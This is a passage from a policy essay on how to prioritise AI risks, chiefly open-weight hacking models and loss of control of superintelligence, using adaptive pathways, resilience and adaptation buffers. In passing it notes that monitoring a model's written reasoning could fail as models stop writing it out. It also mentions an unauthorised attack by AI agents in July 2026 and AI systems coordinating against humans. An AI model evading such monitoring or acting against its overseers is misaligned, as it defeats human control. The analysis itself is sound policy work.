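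For some questions there is no robust plan. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that limiting who can have powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, but would also concentrate the market in a few companies. Releasing models openly would spread power more widely and help defenders, but might make a superintelligence harder to control. A compromise between the two policies could easily fail whether or not a superintelligence is developed.

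### Adaptive pathways

Flood planners have a related method, *adaptive pathways*, that deals with time more directly. The Dutch researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed it for managing water when nobody knows how fast the climate will change. Planners first ask what conditions would make a policy fail, then ask when those conditions might arrive.

Suppose a dike protects a town until the sea has risen by 50 cm. Engineers can work out that limit without a climate forecast. If the sea rises 1 cm a year, the dike lasts 50 years, and if it rises half as fast, the dike lasts 100. A replacement takes 15 years to build, so the town has to start building once the sea has risen 35 cm in the fast case or 42.5 cm in the slow one. Meanwhile, planners measure sea level and map which measures could follow the dike and which early choices would rule out later ones. For example, building houses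 where a wider dike would go would rule out that option.

The same questions work for AI policies.

| Policy | Condition that would make it fail | When that might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the best hacking models only to trusted defenders | Open-weight models reach the same ability | January to July 2027, at the recent lag of four to ten months |
| Watching for misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning | Models can do dangerous tasks without writing their reasoning out | Partly under way, since newer models solve more problems this way |
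| Screening DNA orders against lists of known dangers | AI helps people design dangerous sequences that are not on the lists | Unknown |

Even where the last column is empty, the middle column gives researchers something to measure. For example, screening companies could check every year how many newly designed sequences get past their systems.

Sea level, however, rises slowly enough for people to measure it between decisions. If an AI capability can jump past a limit between two tests, as the rapid gains in hacking by OpenAI's models suggest, planners have to prepare the next safeguard in advance, which again requires estimating when they will need it.

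### Resilience and the adaptation buffer

*Resilience* is a system's capacity to deal with harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes it as the capacity to adapt, and calls for more work on adapting society to AI as well as on changing what AI can do. A planner who prioritises resilience lists the systems that a shock could damage, such as hospitals and power grids, and funds measures that make the damage less likely or less severe.

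Narayanan and Kapoor recommend it because they don't trust forecasts. They call a policy "no regret" if it would help however AI develops, and put three groups of policies under this heading:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
- building technical expertise, including in government
- direct defences, such as early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers

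In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, a May 2026 follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan use the history of computer security as evidence. For years, anyone has been able to download software tools that find flaws at a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had better access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition to the internet was painful, with 15-year-olds able for a time to bring down leading shopping sites.

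The example supports resilience against hacking, where victims can usually repair the damage and learn from it, but it is much weaker evidence about a catastrophe that leaves no chance to recover. Resilience also depends on many organisations acting together, and the essay attributes the American government's poor record so far to slow and obstructed policymaking. A funder who favours resilience must still decide which system to protect first. If it can afford to protect either hospitals or power grids, but not both, it has to ask which is more likely to be attacked, how soon and with what result.

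Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the time to prepare for a dangerous capability is limited. When the capability first appears, only a few companies can afford to build a model that has it, but the cost of copying it then falls quickly. Toner calls the time between its appearance in the best models and its wide spread an *adaptation buffer*. During this period, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by training power grid operators, stockpiling protective equipment or improving disease monitoring.

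People can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of dangerous capabilities, which makes it end later, or by forecasting those capabilities more clearly, which lets defenders start sooner. Toner supports modest delays but thinks that trying to prevent the spread permanently would fail, and would require increasingly intrusive surveillance as the necessary hardware became cheaper.

The main weakness is that the buffer may be too short. Toner wrote that a capability often takes only a couple of years to move from a world-class computing cluster to a laptop. Open-weight models have recently been four to ten months behind the best models in cyber ability, although many of them need more than a laptop to run. The new American policy on synthetic DNA has a 340-day phase-in. A measure with a phase-in that long would take effect after a ten-month buffer had ended, even if officials approved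 it on the buffer's first day, so work on it has to begin before the capability appears.

Developers and governments have taken up similar ideas. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called the present a "defender's window" for strengthening protections before advanced hacking abilities become widely available. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this message because it sells the models it wants defenders to use, but the short lag of open-weight models behind frontier models is good evidence for the claim.

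Ahmed (2026) reports in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* that Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, called on countries in September to "harden and build" their defences. Narayan was responding to a former Anthropic employee's warning about human extinction, and described testing as "good but clearly insufficient". He also said he was much more focused on today's risks, especially in cybersecurity, and that several demanding steps of logic separated them from an existential threat. His call for defences therefore rests partly on a judgement about which risks are closer and more certain.

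### The two risks compared

The table applies sorting by date and the four alternatives to both risks. The figures for expected harm and regret come from the invented examples.

| Method | Hacking with open-weight models | Loss of control of superintelligent AI | Which comes first | Where timing comes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by date | Expected from January to July 2027 | In the long-term group | Hacking | It is the basis of the method |
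| Expected harm | 60 over two years, 90 over ten | 10 over two years, 300 over ten | Hacking over two years, loss of control over ten | The period chosen for the probabilities |
| Triggers | Act now if the trigger was a model at OpenAI's Critical level, reached in September 2026 | Act now if the trigger was an unauthorised attack by AI agents, as in July 2026; wait if it was an attempt to take power | Depends on the wording | The margin between the trigger and the danger |
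| Robust plans and adaptive pathways | Weight security limits theft of the best models | Weight security also helps here | Neither, since a shared measure comes first | The date when a policy's limit is reached |
| Resilience and adaptation buffers | Strengthen networks before open models catch up | Toner excludes it | Hacking | The length of the buffer |

Hacking ranks high under most of the methods because it is close, well documented and open to repair. Loss of control clearly ranks first only when a planner looks ten years ahead, and even then it would lose first place if the available measure could cut the risk by just 1%. Toner leaves out loss of control because people have long experience of adapting to criminals with better tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. A government that relied on resilience alone could therefore neglect this risk because its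 usual methods don't suit it, even if it never judged the risk unlikely or distant.

A planner who sorted by the wiki's dates would not have expected AI systems to coordinate against humans before 2028. One who had chosen an unauthorised attack by AI agents as a trigger would have started to respond to the July break-in that month, whatever date they had in mind. Using a trigger only works if someone thinks of it beforehand and watches for it.
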